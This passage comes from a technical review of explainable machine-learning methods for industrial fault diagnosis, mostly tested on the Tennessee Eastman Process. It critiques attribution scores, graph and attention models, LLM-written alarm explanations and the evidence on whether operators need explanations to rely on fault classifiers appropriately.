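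Gravanis and colleagues wanted to test harder cases with their comparison of integrated gradients and SHAP on an LSTM classifier. Besides agreeing on fault 11, the two methods both highlighted the setting of the feed valve for the loss of feed A. They disagreed on faults 8, 12, 18 and 20. The scores for fault 8 show by how much:

| Variable | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling-water outlet temperature | 6.37 | 1.60 |
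| Reactor cooling-valve setting | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Compressor work | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling-water outlet temperature | −0.24 | 2.28 |
| Stripper temperature | 0.27 | −3.19 |

These differences are weak grounds for Gravanis and colleagues' tentative preference for SHAP, because two correct methods can divide the same output differently, as in the example of x₁²x₂. The paper also doesn't state a baseline for either method, so the differences may come from the baselines as much as from the methods. Nor does it discuss the stripper temperature, whose SHAP score is strongly negative and the second-largest in magnitude. Such a score would normally mean that the reading counted against fault 8.

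The scores in the table average about zero over all variables, which means that Gravanis and colleagues rescaled them, so nobody can use completeness to check the calculation. Averaging over 100 samples also hides the order of events, and it can make the positive and negative scores of the most important variable cancel. Suppose the valve setting scores 0.5 at each of two jumps and −0.1 in each of the eight samples when the stem is stuck. Its average over these ten samples is 0.02, so a temperature that scores a steady 0.05 ranks above it.

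Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation, and *Explainability* uses them when it combines earlier samples. But absolute values don't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) found that counting only positive scores as evidence of an anomaly identified the anomalous variables better than using absolute values. Displaying the scores by variable and time would avoid the problem, although an operator would have to read 1,040 cells instead of a short list.

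### Shapley values for a detector without fault labels

An autoencoder's alarm needs an explanation even more than a classifier's, because it comes without a label. The usual approach is to look for the sensors with the largest reconstruction errors, but this suffers from smearing. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) calculates Shapley values of the total error instead.

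Jang, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Break the Trade-Off Relationship between Detection and Diagnosis Performance*, extended this to an adversarial autoencoder, in which an additional network pushes the compressed features towards a chosen distribution so that unusual features are easier to spot. The alarm depends on an index that combines the compressed features and the reconstruction error, and SHAP divides that index among the sensors. They tested the method on a simulated stirred-tank reactor and on the Tennessee Eastman Process, with single and multiple faults, and found less smearing than with reconstruction-based diagnosis. The journal version, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fault Diagnosis of Industrial Processes* (Jang, Pilario and colleagues, 2025), reports "exact fault diagnosis" for both single and multiple faults.

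The reduction in smearing is plausible, because a variable at its baseline value scores zero, as in the flow-meter example. The same example shows that this advantage can disappear when the load changes. "Exact" here means only that the method picked out the variables the researchers considered faulty, which may not include the physical cause.

### Testing whether the scores describe the network

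Most of these studies judged their explanations by whether the variables they identified made sense. *Explainability*, for example, plotted the most relevant variables for faults 1 and 2 to confirm that they left their normal range. A fault moves many variables, so a method could pass this check by listing the ones that moved most, without using the network.

A removal test, which resets the highest-ranked inputs to normal values, does use the network. It must be compared with resetting inputs at random, because if that lowers the predicted probability of the fault just as much, the ranking is no better than chance. Zhuo and colleagues ran the reverse test by putting faulty values into a normal sample. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust such tests because the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. Retraining after the removal avoids this objection, but the test then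 measures the information in the data, as in the pruning studies.

Planting a known cause is a cleaner test, and Li and colleagues came close to it. They applied Deep SHAP to a convolutional network with 22 measured variables and checked the top-ranked variable for two faults. For fault 10, a random variation in the temperature of feed C, the expected answer was the stripper temperature, and for fault 11 it was the reactor temperature. The method ranked the expected variable first both times, which would happen by chance about once in 484 attempts. Two faults are a small sample, though, and Li and colleagues chose them because the literature already agreed on the answers. The expected variables are ones in which the fault shows, but others might also have been useful to the network. If the network had relied on those instead, a faithful method would have failed the test.

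To test faithfulness, the engineer should introduce the cause in the network's training data rather than in the plant. For example, one could add a small constant to an unimportant product analysis in every training run of fault 14. If the trained network then loses its accuracy on runs without the constant, it has learned to rely on the constant, and a faithful method must rank that analysis near the top. This test would take little effort on simulated data. Gravanis and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *Explainability* report no such test.

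Results from outside process engineering give reason to test attribution scores against direct interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) directly changed 116 internal features of a language model and compared the measured effects with the attribution scores. For SHAP and integrated gradients, the correlation between a feature's score and the size of its effect was only 0.26 to 0.28, and the scores did not significantly predict the direction of the effect. These figures don't carry over to plant sensors, which are very different from a language model's internal features, but they show that methods with sound axioms can still predict the effects of an intervention poorly.

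Attribution has also exposed flaws in networks. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led them to discover that the network's design failed to combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. The scores were useful because they looked wrong to a chemist and the developers then checked the network instead of discarding the explanation.

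## Models built on plant structure, and explanations in words

Attribution methods identify which sensors a trained network used. Some researchers instead build the plant's layout or a readable calculation into the model, so that an engineer can follow its steps. Others have a language model write an explanation of the alarm for the operator.

### Sensors as nodes in a graph

A graph network treats each variable as a node and links the nodes that belong together, for example because a pipe or a control loop connects them. The arbitrary order of the sensors, which troubles convolutional networks, then makes no difference. An adjacency matrix A records the links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. In one round of message passing, each node mixes its own values with those of its neighbours:

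$$H'=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}HW\big)$$

H has one row of values per variable, and all nodes share the learned weights W. The identity matrix I links every node to itself. D holds each node's number of links and keeps nodes with many links from dominating the others.

Suppose the cooling-valve setting, the reactor temperature and the cooling-water outlet temperature are linked in a chain, in that order. The valve setting is 3 standard deviations from normal, the other two readings are exactly normal, and W is 1 for simplicity. Each variable is also linked to itself, so the valve setting has two links and the reactor temperature has three. The reactor temperature therefore receives 3/√(2 × 3), or 1.22.

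| Node | Reading | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-valve setting | 3 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Reactor temperature | 0 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Cooling-water outlet temperature | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

After two rounds, all three nodes are active, even though two of the thermometers' readings never changed. This helps a classifier process each variable in the context of its neighbours, but it also means that an active node is not evidence that its own reading is abnormal.

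### Networks that follow the plant's known layout

Wu and Zhao (2021), in *Process topology convolutional network model for chemical process fault diagnosis*, took the links in their graph network from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram. (This Wu is not the co-author of the 2018 convolutional network.) *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* counts their network among the earliest graph networks for chemical faults and credits it with strong results on the Tennessee Eastman Process. The graph network that narrowly beat Nguyen and Chioua's readable path network was of this type.

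The diagram makes the network's wiring familiar to an engineer, but it is the same for every alarm, so it can't by itself explain a particular alarm. Nguyen and Chioua note that Wu and Zhao did not examine what could be learned from their network's inner values.

Their own path network was meant to fill that gap, and it reached 92.9% on eight selected faults. Filters first pick out features, such as falling slopes, in each variable separately. The features then pass through a separate set of graph layers for each fault, containing only the links on that fault's path through the plant. Earlier papers had inferred these paths from data with statistical methods, so they are not established facts about the plant. The network also takes the absolute value of every scaled reading, which makes a valve that opens too far look the same as one that closes too far.

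The engineer interprets a decision by looking at which nodes exceed their normal activation by five standard deviations. Nguyen and Chioua give one example, a sample taken three minutes after the loss of feed A. Activity spread from that feed's flow and valve setting in the first layer to three chemical analyses, the reactor pressure and several other variables in the graph layers. They take this as confirmation that the network followed the fault's path.

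But the analysers have a delay of at least six minutes, so they could not have registered the fault yet. Their nodes were active because message passing had carried the signal there, as in the table above. The display therefore shows the path the designers drew, not how far the disturbance had travelled. It would look much the same if a later part of the path were wrong. The active nodes in the first layer are better evidence, since they depend on each variable's own readings.

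### A learned graph with expert causes in its training

Zhang (2026), in *Graph Autoencoder Process Monitoring*, tries to learn a causal graph from the data. The idea is that correlations between variables change with operating conditions while causes stay the same, so the stable part of the correlations should be causal. The autoencoder first learns a separate correlation graph for every window of normal data. It then holds its other weights fixed and searches for one graph that minimizes

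$$L=L_{\text{rebuild}}+0.02\,L_{\text{stable}}+0.08\,L_{\text{expert}}+0.01\,L_{\text{sparse}}+0.03\,L_{\text{discrete}}$$

The terms penalize poor reconstruction, distance from the windows' correlation graphs, disagreement with an expert's causal graph, too many links, and links of intermediate strength. A last round of training adapts the autoencoder to the finished graph.

The evidence doesn't justify the word "causal" here. The argument from stability depends on data from varied conditions, but the training set was one run of 960 normal samples. Zhang acknowledges that data may vary too little and adds the expert term to compensate. The main evidence for the learned graph is that it agrees with the expert graph, while graphs based on correlation or transfer entropy do not. However, training rewarded the learned graph for that agreement, and the other two were built without the expert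 graph. A fair test would hide some of the expert's links during training and check whether the method recovered them. On a simulator, one could also move a single valve and see which readings respond.

Zhang also describes a way to find root causes. It selects the smallest part of the graph that connects the abnormal variables and treats the nodes with no incoming links as possible causes. This method can't single out a cause in a control loop where the temperature affects the valve and the valve affects the temperature, because both nodes have incoming links. It also can't identify the temperature of the incoming cooling water as a cause, because that temperature has no sensor and therefore no node. Zhang reports Tennessee Eastman results for detection and the shape of the graph, but no score for root causes.

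The model's detection rate averaged 82.2% over 21 faults, against 70.0% for a similar autoencoder that kept its changing correlation graphs. Its false alarm rate was much higher, at 5.9% against 1.2%, or about 28 false flags a day instead of 6. The F1-scores of 0.896 and 0.822 hardly reflect the extra false alarms, because five-sixths of the test samples are faulty. Some of the gain in detection could come from a more sensitive alarm, but probably not all of it, since detection on fault 5, for example, rose from 27.5% to 99.9%.

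### Does attention find the pipes?

*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, the November 2026 study, gave its network no layout at all. The network learned from normal data alone, starting with links between all 35 variables that remained after feature selection. A graph attention layer computes a score e_ij for each pair, turns the scores into weights, and updates each node v_i with a weighted sum:

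$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{e_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{e_{ik}}},\qquad v'_i=\sigma\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}Wv_j\Big)$$

Researchers often treat the weights α_ij as a map of the process. The study tested this reading against 22 pairs of variables with a known physical connection, taken from control loops, material flows and heat balances. It used simple correlation as the baseline.

| Highest-ranked pairs | Known pairs found by attention | Known pairs found by correlation |
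|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 | 6 |
| 50 | 2 | 7 |

Picking 50 pairs at random would give one or two hits, so attention did no better than chance. Changing the window length and other settings didn't help. A second table in the study lists one hit instead of two among the top 30. The network still detected faults moderately well, with a mean area under the ROC curve of 0.77 over all 20 faults, so detection performance is not evidence that a learned graph matches the plant.

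However, the list of known pairs omits the link that matters most for the sticking reactor valve, between the reactor temperature and the cooling-water valve. It does link the reactor temperature to the flow of liquid from the separator, and the reactor level to the cooling water. If attention had found the omitted link, the test would have counted it as a miss, so the score is a weaker measure of how much physics the network learned. Correlation was scored against the same list, though, and did clearly better.

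The conference version of *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* includes a heat map of the attention weights. Its bright cells form vertical stripes, which means many variables attend to the same few sensors. The largest weights are only about 0.06, roughly twice the 0.029 each sensor would receive if attention were spread evenly.

### Why a high attention weight need not mean influence

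The formula for v′_i multiplies each neighbour's weight by its transformed value. Suppose that, for the reactor temperature node, the stripper level has a weight of 0.7 and a transformed value of 0.1, and the cooling valve has a weight of 0.2 and a transformed value of 3. The stripper level contributes 0.07 and the valve 0.6, but a heat map of the weights would highlight the stripper level.

Softmax also forces the weights to add up to 1, so some sensor looks important even when none is useful. Later layers may also not use the attention layer's output. In the November 2026 network, a second attention layer over time steps receives the same readings, and the recurrent layer can use either layer's output.

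Attention over time has the same weaknesses. Mu and colleagues plotted the average attention to each time step for faults 15 and 17 as a way to interpret their recurrent network. Averages over training can't explain a single alarm, and they did not run the easy test of removing the highlighted time steps to see whether the output changed. Without that test, the plots show where the network put its weights but not which readings determined the label.

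### Separating slow drift from oscillation

Some models are designed to give explanations in terms that process engineers already use. Fouling changes readings slowly, for example, while a sticking valve makes them oscillate. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Fault Classification in the Tennessee Eastman Process*, a 2025 conference paper by Avanashilingam and Velayudhan, splits every signal into a trend and a cycle, trains one classifier on each part, and averages the two sets of probabilities. No run was used for both training and testing. Accuracy rose from 93.19% for a single classifier on the undivided signals to 94.56%. The paper's headline gain of 4.34% averages only the seven faults that improved.

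They describe the result as a "glass-box" model, but both classifiers are large collections of decision trees that nobody can read directly, and the explanations come from SHAP. The design does let an engineer see whether the evidence came from the drift or the oscillation. That could help distinguish a sticking valve from a step change in water temperature, which share the same list of sensors.

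Avanashilingam and Velayudhan leave the interpretation of their scores to process engineers and report no test of the scores. They link the trend in the flow of feed A to fault 5, a change in the condenser's cooling water, but an engineer would expect that flow to mark fault 6, the loss of feed A. The model may rely on an indirect effect, or the fault numbers in the plot may be off by one. It would be worth checking both possibilities before showing the plot to an operator.

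### Diagnosis by a change in a valve's effect

*LaplaceDiag* (2026) comes closer to a readable model, because the quantity that triggers the diagnosis has a physical meaning. It predicts the coming sensor values Y as a sum of two parts:

$$\hat{Y}=b(h)+GU$$

A neural network b predicts how the plant would continue from its recent history h, and a matrix G describes how much each actuator setting in U adds to each sensor value. Once the model has been trained on healthy data, the method freezes b and re-estimates G from recent records by ordinary linear regression. It then compares the new G with the healthy one, allowing for the uncertainty in both.

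In a simplified example, opening a cooling valve by 1% normally lowers a temperature by 0.5 °C. In recent data, opening it a further 2% lowered the temperature by only 0.2 °C beyond the change predicted from history, or 0.1 °C per 1%. The method would flag the valve and report that it has a fifth of its usual effect, an explanation that a maintenance crew can check. If the valve hardly moved during the period, the method can return "not determined" instead of a guess.

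The study checked its diagnoses against known faults not used in training. On a simulation with two pumps, the method identified the weakened pump, and only that pump, in 113 of 120 recordings. An LSTM predicted the healthy sensor values more accurately, with an error of 0.57 to 0.68 mm against 0.91 to 1.45 mm for the method. But when the diagnosis used the LSTM's own actuator effects, it singled out the weakened pump in only 57 recordings and could not rule out either pump in the other 63.

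On the Tennessee Eastman Process, *LaplaceDiag* was right in every evaluation of the sticking reactor valve and in 248 of 249 evaluations of fault 7, the pressure loss in the supply of C. For fault 7, the answer counted as correct was the feed valve that compensates for the lost pressure. That valve is healthy, and the paper calls the result an affected path, not a root cause. The method also rarely detects faults outside the actuators. In the pump simulation, it raised an alarm in only 1 of 30 recordings with a faulty sensor and 7 of 30 with a leak.

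### An account written by a language model

A matrix entry or a bar chart still has to be put into words before a shift crew can discuss it. Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *FaultExplainer*, gave this job to large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots. Their tool works in four steps:

1. PCA monitors the plant, and six consecutive samples above the T-squared limit trigger an alarm.
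2. The tool picks the six variables that contribute most to T-squared at that moment and calculates how far each is from its normal average.
3. The language model receives these six changes with a description of the plant and, in one version of the test, a list of 15 possible root causes.
4. It names three likely causes and explains how each would produce the six changes.

This worked well for the pressure loss in the supply of C, where the explanations would tell an operator more than six percentages would. Both models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, generated explanations in which the flow had fallen, the controller had raised the feed setting to try to compensate, and pressures downstream had dropped as a result.

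PCA detected 11 of the 15 faults. When given the list of causes, GPT-4o included a correct answer among its three candidates for 7 of the 11, and o1-preview did so for 9. The scoring was generous, since it accepted a change in cooling-water temperature as correct for the sticking reactor valve. Khan and colleagues allowed this because the two faults cannot be distinguished from the six changes alone. If an answer counts only when the exact fault is ranked first, GPT-4o got 2 of the 11 faults right and o1-preview got 3. GPT-4o also included the loss of feed A among its three candidates for all 11 faults, and each time explained how it fitted.

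Without the list, both models gave a cause related to the true one for 8 of the 11 faults. That is promising for faults nobody has recorded, although "related" is a looser standard than naming the fault.

### How a fluent account hides a wrong diagnosis

The wrong explanations were as fluent as the correct ones. Fault 10 is a random variation in the temperature of feed C. Among the six changes, the flow of feed A had risen by 44%, and the stripper was using more steam. GPT-4o attributed the fault to a loss of feed A and explained the higher flow as compensation for a "perceived loss". The answer from o1-preview was much better written but equally wrong. It proposed a slow drift in reaction rates, traced its effects through to the stripper, and concluded that this accounted for all six changes.

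Accounting for all six readings is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because in a plant with a recycle stream and many control loops, almost any cause can affect almost any reading by some route. The language model also saw only the variables that PCA had selected, at one moment. If the reading that would identify the fault is not among the six, or if the fault shows in how the readings change over time, the model has to base its explanation on side effects, and the wording does not reveal this. A bar chart that highlights irrelevant sensors may look odd to an engineer, whereas a written explanation links those sensors to the supposed fault.

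A better check is to test what else would have to be true if the explanation were correct. The actual cause of fault 13 is a drift in reaction rates. Without the list, o1-preview attributed the fault to a drop in the flow of feed D, and this explanation again accounted for all six changes. The plant measures that flow directly, but it was not among the six variables. Checking its trend could have tested the explanation.

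The problem would be worse with a deep classifier in place of PCA. A language model given the label "sticking reactor valve" and a few readings can write a sound paragraph about sticking valves without any information about how the network chose the label, so even a plausible paragraph couldn't be a faithful explanation of the network.

### Language models above diagnostic tools

GPT-4o and o1-preview are now old models. Kim's October 2026 study, *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether seven much newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, do better than a specialist classifier alone when given the classifier's answer. It scored only the final label, not the text around it.

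The main test used 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs, 25 for each of six states. Each model received a numerical summary of the 52 variables and a description of the plant and the candidate faults. It diagnosed every run twice from this information alone, to measure how often its answer changed on the same input. It then diagnosed the run a third time with one added sentence giving the label from a specialist, a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier). Kim fixed this procedure before the evaluation.

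On average, the language models alone were right in 64.67% of cases. With the specialist's label they reached 77.43%, which was 5.9 points below the specialist alone, at 83.33% (95% interval for the gap: 0.7 to 12.0 points). Always choosing correctly between the two answers would have given 92.76%, so each source was right in some cases where the other was wrong.

Most of the losses came from ignoring the specialist's good advice. The final answer was still wrong in 140 of the 295 cases where the specialist was right and the language model had been wrong. The models gave up a correct answer less often, in 15 of the 99 cases where the specialist contradicted one. Among the models, Claude Opus 5.5 never accepted a correction, while Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the valid ones but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong.

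| What the language model received | Final accuracy | Corrections missed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's label | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| The same, with its own earlier answer as well | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Label from a random forest instead | 78.2% | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

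Reminding the models of their first answer made them less likely to change it. In a further test, more reasoning effort raised the accuracy of four of the models working alone by 5.2 points, but it did not clearly close the gap with the specialist.

The prompt may have enlarged the gap by encouraging the models to discount the specialist's label, which it described as a prior and not as physical evidence. The choice of specialist may have enlarged it too. Kim picked one that made enough errors and disagreed often enough to study, so the figures don't apply to every classifier. A plant that puts a language model between its classifier and its operators should still compare the final diagnosis with the classifier's own, because the operators may otherwise read a persuasive explanation for a label that the classifier had correctly rejected.

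### Does a readable model cost accuracy?

Nguyen and Chioua build on Rudin's (2019) *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, which argues for readable models where mistakes are serious. Their results are evidence both for and against the common view that engineers have to give up accuracy to get a model they can follow. The path network did better than the LSTM and the convolutional network but worse than the network with the full plant layout. Nguyen and Chioua suggest that the full layout let that network use information from outside the fault's path.

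The path network may outperform the convolutional network because its connections are restricted. With 18 training runs per fault, a network with fewer permitted connections is less able to memorize chance patterns in the training data. The convolutional network dropped from 95.0% on the training data to 87.7% on the test data, while the path network only dropped from 94.1% to 92.9%, though the test set is too small to be sure.

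Other comparisons also suggest that choosing a readable model sacrifices little accuracy. In Kim's test, logistic regression, whose weights an engineer can inspect, got 125 of the 150 runs right, and a random forest of 400 trees got 126. In the pump simulation, the LSTM forecast better but diagnosed worse, the reverse of the expected order. However, in the November 2026 benchmark from IFP Energies nouvelles, a bidirectional LSTM beat the tree-based methods by more than five points. Those methods combine many trees, so they are hardly readable either, and a single small tree would probably have done worse.

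The readable designs seem to give up coverage more than accuracy. The path network handles only faults whose path someone has worked out, which limited it to 8 of the 20. *LaplaceDiag* needs an actuator whose effect has changed, enough variation in the actuator's setting to measure that effect, and, on the Tennessee Eastman data, 19.2 hours of records. A plant could use such a model for the faults it covers and a less readable classifier for the rest, but it would still need another way to check that classifier's alarms.

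## Do operators need explanations before they trust a fault classifier?

Many engineers think it's obvious that operators need explanations before they trust a fault classifier. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026), which is about buildings rather than chemical plants, calls explainability "a prerequisite for adoption". It argues that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, and that an operator who distrusts a system will switch it off. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, also warns that operators may hesitate to rely on systems they can't understand.

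These are mostly predictions about what operators will do. Whether they should rely on an unexplained classifier is a separate matter, and the usual argument that they shouldn't has four premises:

1. The operator has to decide what to do about an alarm and answers for the decision.
2. The classifier will sometimes be wrong in ways that its reported accuracy does not reveal.
3. Without reasons, the operator cannot tell which alarms are wrong.
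4. With an explanation, the operator can tell.

The conclusion is that operators need explanations before they rely on the classifier. But if operators can spot wrong alarms by other means, explanations may be useful but aren't necessary, and explanations that don't help operators spot wrong alarms don't make the classifier any safer to rely on.

### Deciding in the middle of an alarm flood

At the Boxberg power station in Germany, four or five operators run a 900-megawatt unit in shifts of 8 to 12 hours. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues report in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* that the operators call a shift good when little or nothing happens. When something goes wrong, the workload rises sharply, and an operator may have to search hundreds of signals across several screens. The outcome depends heavily on the operator's experience and how alert they still are.

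In one extreme case, the two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion, about one every 2.4 seconds. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the investigation report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. The screens gave no overview of the process, and the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

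The accident supports the premise that people make decisions with serious consequences, and it shows why a classifier is attractive, since one label could replace hundreds of alarms. But it also counts against relying on explanations, because an operator with 2.4 seconds per alarm can't study a chart of 52 attribution scores. A classifier that used the shut valve's indicated position would also have had the same false information as the operators, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would have been based on it.

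The premise also leaves out other people who make decisions. A maintenance engineer may have hours to decide what to do about a sticking valve. The engineers who decide whether to install the classifier can study hundreds of test cases without time pressure, so they may have more use for explanations than the operator does. Even setting aside any legal duty of oversight, the premise is sound, but it doesn't follow that the explanation has to reach the operator at the moment of the alarm.

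### Errors behind a good test score

There is strong evidence that a classifier's accuracy can hide errors, especially in new production modes and with faults it has no category for. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* reports that its research group's deep anomaly detectors had excellent results on Tennessee Eastman data but did very poorly in preliminary tests on a laboratory distillation plant.

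Better tests could correct part of this failure. A company could run the classifier beside its normal alarms for a year without acting on its output, while engineers count its mistakes. That would give a good estimate of the false alarm rate within weeks, but little information about faults that didn't happen during the year, which may include the most dangerous ones. The premise therefore holds best for rare faults.

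### Trust and justified reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is the behaviour of following advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that the two are easily confused. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong advice and act on the difference. Someone who follows every alarm from a very accurate classifier will make mostly good decisions, but without distinguishing correct alarms from false ones.

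To measure this, experimenters often ask for a person's own judgment first, then show the AI's advice and ask again. Two shares matter:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the right answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person kept the right answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

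Displaying explanations can raise operators' trust in a fault classifier while making their reliance on it less justified. Suppose a classifier raises 100 alarms, of which 60 are correct and 40 are false. If the explanations lead an operator to accept more of the false alarms but no more of the correct ones, the operator trusts the classifier more, but a larger share of the alarms they accept are false.

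| | Label only | Label with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Correct alarms followed | 50 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| False alarms rejected | 30 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 72 |

The explanation would score well on a questionnaire. With it, the operator also agrees with the classifier on 82 alarms instead of 60, but makes eight more wrong decisions.

### Other ways to spot a wrong alarm

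The premise that operators can't identify wrong alarms without reasons ignores some alternatives. The simplest is a track record. If a classifier has given n correct diagnoses in a row and conditions stay the same, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a classifier diagnoses its first 30 faults correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 diagnoses without an error, or about 25 years at a plant with one real fault a month. Operators also can't tell from this record whether today's alarm is wrong, although that matters less if errors are very rare and do little harm.

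Calibrated confidence does vary from alarm to alarm. A classifier is calibrated if, among all alarms with a score of 90%, 90% have the right label. These invented test results come from an overconfident one:

| Average score | Alarms | Correct labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 60% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The expected calibration error averages the gaps between score and share correct, weighted by the number of alarms:

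$$\frac{200\times0.15+100\times0.20+50\times0.10}{350}\approx0.16$$

Engineers often correct a classifier's overconfidence with temperature scaling. They divide the inputs of the softmax layer by a number T, which they choose using labelled data held out from training. Setting T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the chosen label.

An operator can act sensibly on a calibrated score without an explanation. If an action costs C and prevents a loss L when the diagnosis is right, the action is worth taking when the probability of a correct diagnosis exceeds C/L. Sending a crew to check a valve might cost 1 unit and prevent a loss of 20, so it is worth doing above 5%. Cutting the feed might cost 15 units to prevent the same loss, so it is worth doing only above 75%. A score of 60% would justify sending the crew but not cutting the feed.

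Calibration holds only on average and only for conditions like those in the test data. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every alarm a score of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help operators tell which alarms are wrong. A score calibrated on benchmark runs, where most samples are faulty, will be far too high in a plant where most are normal. Temperature scaling also doesn't solve the problem of unlisted faults. In the earlier example of deposits on the cooling surface, a temperature of 2 would only reduce the network's confidence in the wrong label from 98% to 84%.

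People may also not use uncertainty scores well. Raees and Papangelis report that showing the AI's uncertainty did not affect whether people relied on it appropriately, though they cite only one experiment for this. At a mining plant in the EXPLAIN project, some operators understood the uncertainty band around a forecast better than others.

A second method can check the first if the two make different mistakes. Suppose two classifiers choose between two labels and each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and a diagnosis they agree on is wrong only 1.2% of the time. But if they learned from the same simulated runs and are both wrong in 8% of cases, a diagnosis they agree on is wrong 8.3% of the time, hardly better than one classifier alone.

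People may follow a model's advice more often for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI model. Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical data. They followed the overall advice more often when the two assessments agreed, but they weren't more cautious when the assessments disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time in both cases.

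Checking the equipment itself is a more independent test than running a second model. A field operator at Boxberg said that someone standing beside an engine can hear strange noises that nobody in the control room would notice. At Milford Haven, looking at the valve could have shown that it was shut.

The claim that operators need explanations before they trust a fault classifier is too strong, because they have other grounds for accepting or rejecting an alarm. But a track record, a calibrated score and a second classifier all work worst for rare and unlisted faults, where operators most need help. A physical check doesn't have that weakness, but it takes time and may put the crew in danger.

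### What process operators ask for

The EXPLAIN project ran from May 2022 to April 2025, with 15 partners from Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden and eight industrial use cases. It covered power generation, mining, pulp and paper, and electronics, so its evidence comes from work that is similar, but not identical, to work in a chemical plant. Its researchers visited sites, built prototypes and showed them to their intended users. According to ITEA, the research programme behind the project, four prototypes reached technology readiness level 6 or higher, which normally means a demonstration in a realistic environment. One partner has launched its vibration-monitoring product commercially.

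The guidebook reports that operators want to keep control of the final decision. They also want to know how uncertain a prediction is and whether something similar has happened before. They think in terms of causes, whereas feature-importance scores often reflect correlations, and the two can conflict. Operators also tend not to separate the model from its explanation, although the EXPLAIN Project recommends evaluating them separately. They may therefore trust or distrust a model because of its explanation, even when the model's performance doesn't justify it.

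Dix and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a display. They trained an autoencoder on normal data from the Boxberg plant and built a dashboard around its alarms. In September 2023 they interviewed five operators, from trainees to people who had worked there for 40 years, for about 15 minutes each. All five found the dashboard very helpful. They also agreed that AI may alert the operator but must never intervene on its own.

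| What the dashboard showed | How operators expected to use it |
|---|---|
| Each sensor's share in the anomaly | To decide where to send a field operator; rated most helpful |
| Actual trend beside the expected normal trend | To avoid a slow manual search for the normal limits |
| Alarms related to the anomaly | To save time when they have to decide quickly |
| Similar past situations | To find a known remedy in the logbook |

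Most of these requests are about the plant rather than the network. An operator who asks what happened last time, for example, wants to know about a clogged mill. Dix and colleagues recognize this and describe their dashboard as giving insight into the state of the process.

Like a contribution plot, the popular sensor chart can attribute part of a fault to healthy sensors, because it adds up each sensor's reconstruction error. The trend display has the same problem, because its "normal" trend is the autoencoder's reconstruction. In the earlier PCA example with the broken flow meter, such a display would show the operator a "normal" trend below the healthy valve signal.

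The operators rated helpfulness, and the dashboard ran on exported data, not on the live plant. The interviews didn't test whether anyone could use the display to recognize a false alarm. The operators also feared that "chronic dissenters" would use the buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly to reject everything, and that retraining would then make the system suppress real anomalies.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

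An explanation can expose a wrong alarm only if it looks different from the explanation of a correct one. If the network relied on an irrelevant sensor, a faithful explanation would show it. But if the network mistakes fault 11 for a sticking reactor valve, the explanation will probably look the same to the operator as one for a valve that really is sticking.

Research with process operators offers only indirect evidence. In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a forecasting dashboard with 14 control room operators, eight from a mining company and six from a pulp producer. They hid the forecast and asked each operator to predict it from the explanations. Only two operators in each industry used the explanations. The others made their predictions in their usual way, from the sensors they normally watch. All eight mining operators had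 trouble finding what they needed, and follow-up questions revealed that the dashboard left out sensors they normally use.

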